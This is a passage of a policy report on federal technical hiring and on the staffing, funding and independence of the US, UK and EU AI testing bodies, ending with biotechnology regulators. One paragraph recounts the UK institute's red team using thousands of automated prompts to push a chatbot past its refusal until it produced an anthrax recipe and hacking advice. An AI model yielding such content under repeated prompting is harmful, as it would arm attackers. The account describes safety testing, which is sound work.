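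In contrast, rebuilding.tech reports that agencies often need six to nine months to fill critical technical roles. Both accounts could be right, since an average can include many quick hires and some very slow ones. The average also leaves out vacancies that are never filled, and only 51% of postings on the federal jobs website lead to a hire, according to rebuilding.tech. Start dates are uncertain too, because the GAO's inspector general recommended better records of when each hiring action began.

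CAISI accepted applications for 20 days, which is a quarter of an 80-day hiring target. The inspector general warned that good candidates may take other jobs while they wait. But some of the delay at the GAO came from panels where specialists questioned candidates, and an agency that dropped those panels would hire faster but know less about the people it hired.

### Letting specialists judge the applicants

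In 2019 the U.S. Digital Service, a team of technologists in the White House, worked with OPM to test a hiring method called Subject Matter Expert Qualification Assessment (SME-QA). The method changes who decides whether an applicant is qualified, but not the rules on pay or veterans' preference.

The U.S. Digital Service's *SME-QA Hiring Pilot Final Report* (2019) describes a hiring process in which specialists in the field first meet personnel staff to agree on what a new employee must be able to do from the first day. The specialists then read the first two or three pages of each applicant's résumé and interview promising applicants by phone, usually twice. Only applicants who pass every stage count as qualified, and personnel staff then apply veterans' preference to that group.

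The team ran hiring pilots for IT specialists at the Department of Health and Human Services and the Department of the Interior. Of the 164 people who applied at Health and Human Services, 103 passed the résumé review, 54 passed the first interview and 36 passed the second. The table compares the pilots with earlier hiring at the same departments.

| | Health, earlier hiring | Health, pilot | Interior, earlier hiring | Interior, pilot |
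|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants who qualified | 51% | 22% | 95% | 11% |
| Number who qualified | 124 | 36 | 73 | 25 |
| Number whom managers selected | 3 | 7 | 0 | 13 |

At Interior, the old method rated 95% of applicants qualified, but managers selected none of them. In the pilot, managers selected 13 of the 25 applicants rated qualified, or 52%. Some sources misdescribe this result, including rebuilding.tech, which reports that the proportion of qualified applicants reaching managers rose from 0% to 52%. Those percentages are the share of applicants rated qualified whom managers selected.

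The pilот results are encouraging, but they are not a fair comparison with the old method. Interior's earlier figures come from one round of hiring. To join a pilot, an agency had to provide five specialists and have at least five vacancies, so its managers were probably keener to hire than most. The U.S. Digital Service also managed the projects, which kept them moving. A department that was ready to fill several posts and had outside help might have selected more people under the old method too. A manager's choice is also only a prediction of good work, and the team did not report how the new employees performed.

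Managers made their first selections 11 to 16 days after receiving the list, compared with a government average of 37 days. Preparing the list took longer, 3.5 months at Health and Human Services and 2.5 months at Interior. In a second round of pilots, better software for reviewing résumés and booking interviews cut the preparation time to 5.5 weeks.

The method uses a lot of specialists' time. A group of eight to ten specialists could not handle more than 100 to 200 applications, so both pilots closed applications at the end of the day they reached 100. Each was open for only two days, which the team admitted favoured fast applicants and people who had heard about the job in advance. At CAISI, the specialists best able to judge applicants for AI evaluator jobs are the current evaluators, and interviewing takes them away from testing.

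The U.S. Digital Service published later results, broken down by agency, for 17 rounds of hiring. Of 6,450 applicants, 933 passed, managers selected 406 and 274 accepted offers. The weakest result came from the Environmental Protection Agency, which regulates the engineered alga described earlier. For four IT specialist vacancies, it drew 102 applicants, of whom two passed and one took a job. Better screening can keep an agency from hiring the wrong person, but it does not bring in more good applicants.

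In the customer experience, data science and grants rounds, which several agencies seem to have shared, only 94 of 203 selections led to an accepted offer, compared with 180 of 203 in all the other rounds. This may be because two agencies sharing a list chose the same person, who could accept only one offer. Low pay might explain why data scientists refused, but it is a less likely reason for grants managers, who refused even more often.

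### From the AI Talent Surge to the US Tech Force

In October 2023 President Biden ordered agencies to recruit more people with AI skills, an effort known as the AI Talent Surge. It brought in around 250 people in its first year, according to LawAI's *US Tech Force*, and the government planned to hire 500 more by September 2025. Brookings counted 318 federal job listings that asked for AI skills in 2024, up from 184 in 2021 but still only about 8% of technical listings. A third of AI listings since 2016 used faster hiring routes, about twice the rate for other technical jobs.

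The second Trump administration then set out to shrink the workforce. The government lost almost 20,000 technology employees in 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW. Across the whole government, 386,826 people left between January 2025 and January 2026 and about 122,000 joined, according to Fortune (2026). OPM expected a lower total of 317,000 departures for 2025 and said that more than 90% were through voluntary programmes and natural attrition.

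Many of the employees counted as leaving voluntarily took deferred resignation, an offer of months of paid leave to anyone who agreed to quit, while agencies were also dismissing people. Some would have retired anyway, and others may have resigned because they expected to lose their jobs. Their personnel files would not distinguish between these two groups.

Recent recruits were easier to dismiss, because new federal employees serve a probationary period. Federal News Network's *Federal workforce losses had steeper impact on probationary employees* (2026) reports the GAO's finding that 19% of probationary employees left during 2025, compared with 15% of all employees. At the Department of Energy, the figures were 34% and 19%. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, however, probationary staff left less often than their colleagues. Many people from the AI Talent Surge must have been on probation,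 but Brookings could not establish how many of them left.

Some agencies soon began to replace the people they had lost. The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies the civil service, matched 20,557 employees who had taken deferred resignation with new hires in the same office and occupation. MeriTalk's *Agencies Rehired for Over 20K Roles After Deferred Resignations, Analysis Finds* reports that replacements in ordinary graded posts started an average of 1.4 grades lower, and that about 63% of all the new hires had never worked for the federal government. A simple headcount would show no loss from these replacements. In technical regulation, a junior replacement might know more about current AI models than the person who left, but much less about how the agency decides cases.

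The Tech Force was the administration's main attempt to bring technologists into government. It mostly offers early-career engineers and data specialists two-year stints. OPM tests and screens applicants centrally, and agencies choose from its lists. At launch, Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for 'Tech Force' federal hiring initiative* (2025) reported a target of 1,000 hires by the end of March 2026, with salaries of about $130,000 to $195,000. Mahmood reports more than 35,000 expressions of interest in the first month.

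By May 2026 the programme had hired 180 to 200 people, but only ten had started work. About 60 had started by June. FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) gives the latest count of about 500 engineers at work, from a talk by OPM's director on 17 November. That was half the original goal of 1,000, more than seven months after the original deadline. OPM insists that it will reach the goal.

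A shortage of applicants can hardly explain the delay, since so many people were interested. Kupor told Nextgov/FCW that agencies' personnel offices were confused about which rules applied and unused to hiring from a central list. The chief information officer at the Department of Energy complained of lengthy procedures for bringing in new staff. Pete Waterman, who runs the government's security approvals for cloud services, blamed veterans' preference in a public post and was temporarily put on administrative leave as a result. OPM has since planned to have AI agents conduct first interviews with Tech Force applicants, according to CBS News' *AI interviews rolling out for some federal government hires, sources say*. This could spare specialists much of the work that SME-QA required of them, but the interviews would need to be tested to see whether they pick the same people as specialists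 do.

The Tech Force is also small compared with the losses. If it recruited 1,000 people every year and all of them stayed for two years, it would have 2,000 members at a time, a tenth of the number of technology workers who left in 2025. Its members are not equivalent replacements for those workers either. Most enter at one of the highest grades on the main federal pay scale, but a person familiar with the programme told Nextgov/FCW that the applicants lacked the usual experience for that grade. The first to start had graduated from college the year before. The older U.S. Digital Corps paid its recruits in Washington $86,000 and tried to move them into permanent jobs, but it has not taken in a new class since Trump returned to office.

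A count of engineers is weak evidence about regulation. Kupor plans to bring more Tech Force members into OPM to look for fraud in federal employees' health insurance, and each will count towards the 1,000 just as an AI evaluator at CAISI would. To find out whether filling a post improved regulation, a researcher would have to link staff records to the agency's decisions, for example by checking whether reviewers found more errors in companies' test reports after a specialist arrived.

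### Why the posts are hard to fill

Low pay and slow hiring are the most common explanations for why government struggles to recruit technical experts, and they probably matter for different people. The Tech Force pays early-career engineers more than the government usually pays beginners, and tens of thousands of people showed interest in it. For them, the hiring process seems to be the bigger obstacle. An experienced frontier-model evaluator faces a much larger cut in income and may also have to sell shares, so faster hiring would do little to change that person's mind. The people most deterred by pay may never apply, in which case hiring records would not include them.

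Mahmood agrees about pay and process but adds that technologists see government as a low-prestige employer that does not reward merit. In 2018, federal technology specialists over 60 outnumbered those under 30 by four to one, and in a later survey only 47% of federal workers thought their workplace meaningfully recognised differences in performance. These figures are consistent with government being an unattractive employer, but an agency could also have an old workforce because its entry-level pay is low or its staff rarely leave.

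Mahmood also blames diversity, equity and inclusion rules, arguing that they made hiring less meritocratic and put off AI experts, but cites no measure of how many stayed away because of them. President Biden's 2021 order, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, presented such rules as a way to help government recruit and keep talented people. President Trump ended the diversity programmes in January 2025, but the effect on recruitment is hard to isolate because he froze hiring on the same day and large staff cuts followed. Later interest in the Tech Force could have come from the end of the programmes, a publicity campaign or unusually high pay for junior staff.

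Another explanation is that the 2025 cuts made government look like an insecure employer. Dawn Locke, a director at the GAO, pointed out that OPM was now trying to attract early-career workers after its own guidance and the president's orders had led more than 50,000 of them to leave. In August 2026 OPM set a goal that at least 33% of outside hires should be early in their careers (Newhouse 2026, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*). Mahmood argues, by contrast, that strong protection against dismissal makes managers afraid to hire. Both effects could be real, because one concerns applicants and the other concerns managers. A specialist considering a two-year post may not care much about job security, but someone who hopes to spend ten years learning how an agency regulates engineered microbes has good reason to.

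Agencies may also hire few specialists because they have become used to buying the work. Brookings looked at more than 1,600 federal uses of AI for which agencies had said who developed the system. Contractors had helped develop about 63% of them, and 72% of those in full use. Brookings suggests that agencies may be able to build a prototype themselves but need a contractor to put it into service. An equally possible explanation is that newer projects rely more on agencies' own staff.

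Contractors may cost more than federal employees. In FedManager's *Federal Hiring Push, Contractor Cuts, Faster Retirements*, Kupor described some of them as full-time employees in disguise who receive 25% to 100% more than a federal employee would. OPM has asked agencies to plan for both groups in one budget and to look for contractor money they could spend on employees instead. Until they do, staff records will leave out part of the workforce. An agency that lost ten data scientists and then paid a firm for the same ten people's time would record a large fall in expertise, although the work might continue much as before. The agency would probably have no one on its own staff who could tell whether the firm's work was any good.

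## Case histories of government AI testing bodies

The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union each employ specialists to examine frontier AI models. The American and British governments founded their testing bodies in 2023, and on 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for these models. All three compete for much the same recruits, so their histories give some idea of what helps a government attract experts and what stops it from using them.

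Among these bodies, only the EU's AI Office can force a company to cooperate. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request access to a model. The maximum fine for breaking the rules is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. CAISI's tests are voluntary, and the UK AI Security Institute also depends on developers' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*.

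### CAISI in 2026

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute under President Biden. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025 and told it to focus more on national security and foreign developments. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan then gave it seventeen tasks, including researching AI security and comparing American models with foreign ones, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, a recruitment page from December 2025.

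In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became CAISI's director, and within days the White House asked him to resign. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reports that the White House acted after realising that Burns had worked for Anthropic. A June Wall Street Journal story, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, reports that some officials linked the decision to the administration's feud with the company.

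Burns's work at Anthropic created a possible conflict of interest, because CAISI tests the company's models. But that work was probably also part of what qualified him, and a government that rules out everyone who learned to test frontier models at a company will have very few candidates.

Chris Fall took over about a week after the reports of Burns's removal. He had managed research at the Department of Energy and at MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the government. In early May CAISI published an assessment of a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It also announced plans to work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company, but White House officials told it to take the announcement down while they finished an executive order.

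President Trump signed the order on 2 June. It directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and it let the NSA's director decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. About a week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government implemented the order. CAISI kept testing models internally.

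There is a reasonable case for keeping some results secret, since a detailed report on which model is best at finding security flaws could help an attacker choose one. But the reported instruction covered all of CAISI's model assessments, including some with an obvious public use. In a letter of 26 June to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, the Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) pointed out that CAISI had helped American businesses avoid DeepSeek's models by revealing serious security weaknesses in them. He accepted that the NSA should have a large role but asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible.

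Fall had been in the job for three months when his resignation became public on 20 July. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, gives no reason for it but reports that a Commerce Department official said everyone had understood the appointment to be temporary. If so, his departure is weak evidence of a quarrel, but CAISI had lacked a permanent leader since April. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head, and Commerce officials expected to name a successor within weeks.

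They had not done so by November. In the meantime, CAISI received another name. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced on 29 September that Trump had ordered a replacement for the term "artificial intelligence", and by mid-October the press was calling CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Some joint work still appeared under the new name, such as the chemistry questions that Scale AI published.

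On 12 October the news site The Information reported a plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* summarises the report, in which a White House official said the center's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes decisions on AI. A Commerce official also told The Information that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center about six months earlier. If that is right, Cairncross was already helping to run CAISI when he told it to stop publishing.

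An Associated Press story of 8 November, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), described the arrangement in more detail. Two former government officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, said that the White House had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared that the White House might change or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that closer ties to the president might bring the center more attention and money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center. No public evidence shows that anyone has altered a finding, but with no new assessments published, outsiders would find it very hard to tell.

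### How much money CAISI has

Published accounts give CAISI's budget as $10 million, $11 million or $15 million. Congress provided up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, gets $15 million by adding half of a $10 million loan from a government technology fund that CAISI could spend over two years. NIST uses $11 million as the base for calculating its 2027 request. It has not explained the extra million, which may be an adjustment for rising costs.

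For 2027, the administration asked to raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million, according to *NIST Budget Update*, a June presentation (Gates and Szakal, 2026). IFP gives the request as $27 million, and rounding could account for the difference. The same request would cut laboratory funding at NIST, CAISI's parent agency, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, and the House's draft would cut it slightly further.

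Members of Congress have discussed larger budgets for CAISI. H.R. 9363, which a House committee approved unanimously in June, would give CAISI a permanent basis in law and $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, told a hearing in July that CAISI really needed closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He had proposed an amendment for $100 million but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what the work would cost.

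To estimate that cost, IFP listed CAISI's tasks, asked people at leading testing organisations how many staff each task would need, and compared the results with bodies such as the British institute. It concluded that a limited centre running basic evaluations would need $26 million a year, and one that could do everything in the Action Plan would need $84 million. IFP favours a larger CAISI, but its assumptions are public. It assumes a salary of $195,200 per employee, or about $350,000 with benefits and other costs. It adds 10% for overheads, then another 10% for contractors and 8% for computing.

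Under these assumptions, each employee costs $350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18, or about $454,000 a year. Dividing a budget by that figure gives a rough headcount.

| Annual amount | Where the figure comes from | Staff it would support |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Appropriation for fiscal 2026 | 22 |
| $15 million | Appropriation plus half of the loan | 33 |
| $20 million | H.R. 9363 | 44 |
| $28 million | Request for fiscal 2027 | 62 |
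| $84 million | IFP's estimate for all of CAISI's tasks | 185 |
| $100 million | Obernolte's estimate | 220 |

The numbers in the last column are probably a little low for support staff, who cost less than IFP assumes, and too high for senior researchers, who cost more. They also exclude staff whom other agencies lend to CAISI for free. Still, a body with 20 or 30 people and seventeen tasks can assign only one or two employees to most tasks, so one resignation could end a line of work.

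### The UK AI Security Institute

The British institute grew out of a 2023 meeting between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak announced it that November at a summit of world leaders. By May 2026 it had roughly 100 employees, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The Cooperative AI Foundation, which hired one of the institute's strategists as its chief executive, wrote in 2026 that the institute had grown from dozens of staff to hundreds. The lower figure may count only some categories of staff.

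Sources also give different figures for its budget. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion article from September 2026, gives annual spending of about £66 million and a government grant of £240 million in 2025, which would last a little over three and a half years at that rate. The New York Times puts total government backing at £360 million. In October the government promised another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. At the exchange rate of May 2026, £66 million is about $88 million, nearly nine times CAISI's appropriation and slightly more than IFP thinks CAISI would need for all its work.

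The institute spends part of this money on a red team, a group that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. The New York Times watched four of the team's experts ask a chatbot how to make anthrax. When the chatbot refused, they used their own program to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts until it gave a list of materials and a recipe. The team took about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. The institute passes such results to the company that made the system, which tries to fix the fault and reports back.

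Adam Beaumont (2025), then the institute's director, wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that it had tested more than 30 models. This is the institute's own account, but much of the work is public. It includes a report on trends in what frontier models can do, a *Science* paper with more than 76,000 participants on how AI persuades people, and free testing software that other governments and companies use. The institute shares a good deal of its other research only with certain agencies and companies. Its researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained, which limits what they can learn from tests.

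The institute has had good access to models, but that access is not guaranteed. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to test Mythos, a model the company had kept from the public because of its hacking ability. The institute published findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. In September it wrote that nobody outside the United States had access to the next version, Mythos 5.1, and the press reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* (Indian Express) reports that a British minister confirmed in October that testers were working on the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The minister admitted that a country relying on someone else's technology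 had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

The institute's leadership and place in government have changed too. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reports that Beaumont, from the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced the founding director, Oliver Ilott, when Ilott was promoted within government. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reports that Henry de Zoete, a government adviser who had helped set up the institute, became director in August 2026. A month later, the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced the chief technology officer's appointment as vice-chair.

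In July the UK government broke up the department that housed the institute. The government's *Machinery of Government changes* set out the institute's transfer to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government. The Institute for Government, a think tank, called the break-up a mistake because three departments would now have to coordinate work that one had done. The AI institute had three directors in about a year and a new parent department. Unlike Burns, Ilott and Leung stayed in government, and the new director already knew the organisation.

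### The EU AI Office

The AI Office has the strongest powers, and it has to enforce a law as well as run tests. In July 2026 it had 145 people in six teams, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety, according to a European Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Other reports from that summer mention 35 or 36 people but don't always make clear whether these are lawyers and case handlers, model testers, or some of each. Few of the 145 can have the skills to test a model.

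Associated Press' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) described the office as already growing by 38 people, but according to Soares, the Commission had only proposed these posts, which depended on the EU's 2027 budget. The office therefore began enforcing the law with the staff it had.

The European Commission's AI Office started using its investigatory powers under the EU AI Act by sending companies formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the first requests to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. In one set, the office asked developers about the safety and security of their models, including independent testing and monitoring after release. It sent another set to more than 30 companies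 that had not published adequate summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the office.

Each reply needs a reader who can tell when an answer is incomplete. If the 34 people in regulation and compliance each took one company from the second set, almost none of them would be free for the developers of the most dangerous models. When a reply is inadequate, the office can evaluate the model itself, which takes different skills. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) lists restricting a model's market access among the office's powers, and a developer facing such a decision would surely challenge the tests behind it.

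Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigns for strong enforcement, told Soares that the office should concentrate its few staff on the handful of companies with the most capable models. That would make sense if those models account for most of the risk, but a smaller company with a careless safety team would get almost no oversight. *EU blir världens AI-polis*, a business news article from the Swedish outlet Dagens PS, says the office probably needs more than 150 enforcement staff, but doesn't show how anyone reached that figure. It attributes slow recruitment largely to the EU's rigid pay scales. This fits the earlier theory about compressed pay, though the Commission's procedures and location may also deter some people.

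### What the British institute did differently

The table sets the three bodies side by side. Its pay figures for CAISI come from the job notice discussed in the previous section.

| | CAISI (US) | AI Security Institute (UK) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power over developers | None | None | Information, evaluations and fines (from August 2026) |
| Staff | Perhaps 20 to 35, estimated from its budget (2026) | About 100 (May 2026) | 145, of whom 38 in AI safety (July 2026) |
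| Yearly funding | $10 million appropriation (fiscal 2026) | About £66 million (September 2026) | Part of the EU budget |
| Pay for technical staff | $121,785 to $197,200 (February 2026) | £65,000 to £145,000 for most offers (summer 2026) | EU pay scales |
| Unreleased models | By agreement with developers | By agreement; no access to Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 | Can request access by law |
| Public work | No new model assessments since June 2026 | Trends report, research papers, testing software (2025) | Code of practice (July 2025) |
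| Leaders and staff | No permanent director (November 2026) | New director (August 2026) | Slow recruitment (August 2026) |

The British institute's success in hiring does not appear to come from higher pay. Its top salary for staff below the senior leaders, £145,000, was worth about $195,000 in May 2026, almost the same as the $197,200 at the top of CAISI's range. Its lowest technical salary was worth about $87,000, well below CAISI's minimum. Many employees evidently did not come for the money, since the New York Times reports that they gave up packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies.

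The UK's AI Security Institute gets around the ordinary civil service pay scale by adding a "technical allowance" to base pay, according to its *Expression of Interest*, a recruitment notice from summer 2026. At the highest level, the base is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395, which nearly doubles the salary. The two highest levels have the same base pay and differ only in the allowance. An agency can use such an allowance to pay more for scarce skills without raising everyone else's salary, which was the problem with the five data scientists in the earlier example. However, the allowance only brought British pay up to the American level. London's AI companies may pay less than San Francisco's, in which case the same salary would be more competitive in London.

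Faster hiring may have helped. Peter Wallich, a former adviser at the institute, said in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that the institute had tried "class approvals", which let it recruit a category of specialists more quickly while keeping interviews and oversight. The institute can also consider applicants of any nationality. But Wallich complained about rigid promotion rules and slow security clearance, which can keep experts who have not lived long in the UK out of classified discussions. He thought that some well-meant practices, such as hiding applicants' names, made it harder to recognise unusual technical talent. CAISI can also speed up recruitment, using direct-hire authority, so hiring rules alone are unlikely to explain a difference of this size.

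Britain didn't have much of a head start either, since both governments founded their institutes in the same year. But Britain paid for a large research team early on, while CAISI's appropriation stayed at $10 million for three years. A bigger budget pays for more posts and more computing, and it probably also helps with recruitment, because researchers like to work with able colleagues. Of the explanations considered here, the organisation's total budget looks stronger than individual salaries.

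Autonomy is harder to judge. The British institute is part of a ministry and advertises its direct links to the prime minister's office. Leung advised the prime minister on AI while serving as the institute's chief technology officer. The institute has outlasted two changes of prime minister, one of them a change of governing party. Political leaders gave it money and access and, as far as anyone has reported, let it go on publishing. This counts against the idea that a testing body must keep its distance from political leaders, and gives some support to those who expect CAISI to gain from closer ties to the White House.

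That freedom may help with recruitment. The British notice promises opportunities to publish and to follow research ideas "without product pressure", which a company can't easily match. Published work also helps scientists keep a reputation that other employers can see. CAISI would find it harder to make the same promise after June 2026. If Congress raises CAISI's budget to $28 million while the restriction on publishing stays in place, its next round of hiring will give some idea of whether funding or the freedom to publish matters more.

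The two governments also handled links to Anthropic differently. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who helped found the British institute and now chairs it, invested early in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the institute. Anthropic's value has since risen from about $4 billion to possibly $900 billion, so selling cost him a large gain. The sale removed the clearest financial conflict and kept an experienced person in the job. It didn't remove the friendships and shared opinions behind worries about cultural capture, but hiring from any other leading AI company wouldn't avoid them either.

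Close ties to the government have not always made the institute answerable to Parliament. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained to de Zoete in September that the institute had taken almost two months to answer a committee's request for a meeting and had then offered a date when members would be away. A testing body with 100 employees has more time for such meetings than one with 25, so a shortage of staff does little to excuse the delay.

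### What a regulator in the Commerce Department would need

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for a frontier AI regulator in the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, but none is law. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December article in the newsletter Transformer, reports that each would set up evaluations of AI models and let the government block dangerous ones. Staff who now advise developers would need results good enough to justify a ban, so many of them would have to be able to check or produce a result themselves. The regulator would also need lawyers who could defend those results against a company with far more experts.

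The proposals differ in where they would put the strain:

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Without a fixed standard to apply, officials would presumably have to judge more cases on their merits, which takes more knowledge.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. CAISI can turn down a voluntary test when it is busy, but a licensing body has to deal with every application, including several that arrive in the same week.
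- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, so someone would have to measure that growth reliably from one model to the next.

Placing four government evaluators at each of six developers would take 24 people, slightly more than CAISI's whole appropriation for 2026 would support on IFP's assumptions, and would leave nobody to review their work. Evaluators who work alongside a company's employees every day may also come to see risks as the company does. The government could move them between companies every year or so, but each move would lose some of the knowledge they had built up.

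Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start after 18 months. Federal hiring takes about 100 days on average, so that leaves enough time to recruit if the money arrives at the beginning, but little time to teach a good software engineer to judge biological risks. Kratsios told the House hearing in July that CAISI needed to attract talented people for "tours of duty", but a regulator staffed mainly this way might lose its first evaluators soon after they had learned how its cases worked.

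### Limits of the comparison

Three bodies are too few to separate the effects of pay, funding, powers and political support, because they differ in all of these at once. They are also among the most prominent of their kind. Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have similar institutes, and a government that tried and failed to hire AI specialists would attract little attention. The AI Office has had its enforcement powers for only four months. Much of what is known about CAISI's year comes from anonymous officials, and some of the praise for the British institute rests on its own reports. The number of models tested or faults found is also weak evidence that the public is safer, since a company may repair one fault and leave another that no tester noticed.

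Comparing CAISI in May 2026 with CAISI in June 2026 avoids some of these problems. Its budget, pay scale and legal powers stayed the same, and most of its specialists presumably stayed too. Developers still thought well of it. OpenAI, which might have preferred a weaker examiner, called for the center to receive more resources and responsibilities, and an OpenAI executive praised the sophistication of its tests. Yet its public assessments stopped, by all accounts because of an instruction from above rather than a lack of skill.

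The pressure came from inside the government, partly from officials who cited security, while at least one large company wanted the regulator to be stronger. This differs from the usual picture of regulatory capture, and rules about gifts or later jobs in industry would not have prevented it. A law could give the center a director with a fixed term and a duty to publish whatever would not endanger security, with someone outside the White House deciding disputed cases. The drawback is that a bad director would also be hard to dismiss.

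The British institute's specialists tested Mythos within days in April 2026. They were just as able in September, but they could not test Mythos 5.1 because Anthropic did not give them the model.

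## Case histories of biotechnology regulators

Developers of engineered plants, animals and microbes in the United States usually need a permit, a registration or an approval before they can release or sell the organism, whereas an AI developer can decline to give its model to CAISI or the British institute. The agencies that grant these permissions are decades older than the AI testing bodies and employ far more scientists. Their history gives some idea of how an established technical regulator copes when its subject changes quickly and when the government cuts its staff.

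### How the United States divides the work

Since 1986 a federal policy called the Coordinated Framework has split biotechnology among three agencies, which apply older kinds of law on pests, pesticides, food and drugs. Staff of the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) describe the split in *The Future of Biotechnology Regulation* (2026):

- The Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), part of the Department of Agriculture (USDA), decides whether an engineered organism could harm plants.
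- The EPA regulates plants that make their own pesticide, as well as industrial microbes such as the alga described earlier.
- The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) looks at food safety. Developers of engineered crops consult it voluntarily, but nearly all of them do. It also regulates engineered animals, and it treats each deliberate change to an animal's genome as a new animal drug, even in cattle raised for meat.

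A single product can need several sets of specialists. US agencies took two years to review a papaya engineered to resist a virus that was ruining Hawaiian farms, and growers could plant it commercially from 1998. The developer of a mosquito engineered to have only non-biting male offspring applied to USDA for field trials in 2010 and still had no full American approval fifteen years later. USDA passed the case to the FDA in 2011, the FDA worked on an environmental assessment until 2016, and the EPA then took over and supervised field trials from 2021 to 2024.

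Brazil's regulators took nine years to review the mosquito, from 2011 to 2020, but they did approve its sale. NSCEB credits the mosquito with a 90% fall in the insects that spread dengue there. Expertise may explain little of the difference between the two countries. NSCEB's staff blame the American delay on changes in which agency was responsible, and do not claim that any of the three agencies lacked people who understood mosquitoes. Each change would still have wasted some knowledge, because new reviewers had to learn a case that others already knew.

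Some governments share reviewers to avoid wasteful duplication. Canada's health department and the food regulator for Australia and New Zealand have assessed products together. More often, each country repeats the work. Eighteen countries and the EU have issued 162 separate approvals for one bacterial protein that protects crops from insects.

### A chestnut tree at three agencies

Blight, a fungal disease, destroyed most of America's chestnut trees in the early twentieth century. The State University of New York's College of Environmental Science and Forestry has engineered a chestnut, Darling 54, to tolerate it. The college filed its first petition to deregulate the tree in January 2020, according to the Breakthrough Institute (2026), a think tank that supports agricultural biotechnology. The USDA's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) released the tree from its rules more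 than six and a half years later, on 27 August 2026 (*USDA Deregulates American Chestnut Engineered for Enhanced Blight Tolerance*).

Part of the review was routine. According to the petition from SUNY-ESF, the developers inserted two genes at a single place in a genome of more than 30,000 gene pairs. One gene produces OxO, an enzyme that helps the tree tolerate the fungus. The other is a marker for identifying cells that have taken up new DNA, and regulators had already assessed it in many other plants. To compare the modified plant with the ordinary one, APHIS needs a molecular biologist to identify what has changed, a plant pathologist to judge whether the tree is more prone to disease, and someone who can judge whether it might become a weed.

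A specialist could read the petition carefully and still miss that it gave the wrong name for the tree's event, the particular insertion of DNA. An earlier draft environmental statement from APHIS calls the tree Darling 58. In August 2024 the college revised its petition with an "event name correction", according to *Comments to the United States Department of Agriculture (USDA-APHIS)* (2025) by CBAN, a Canadian network that monitors genetic engineering. A reviewer given the wrong name may look for the genes in the wrong part of the genome. Finding such an error requires sequencing the tree's DNA, which in the terms used earlier means producing a result and not just judging an argument.

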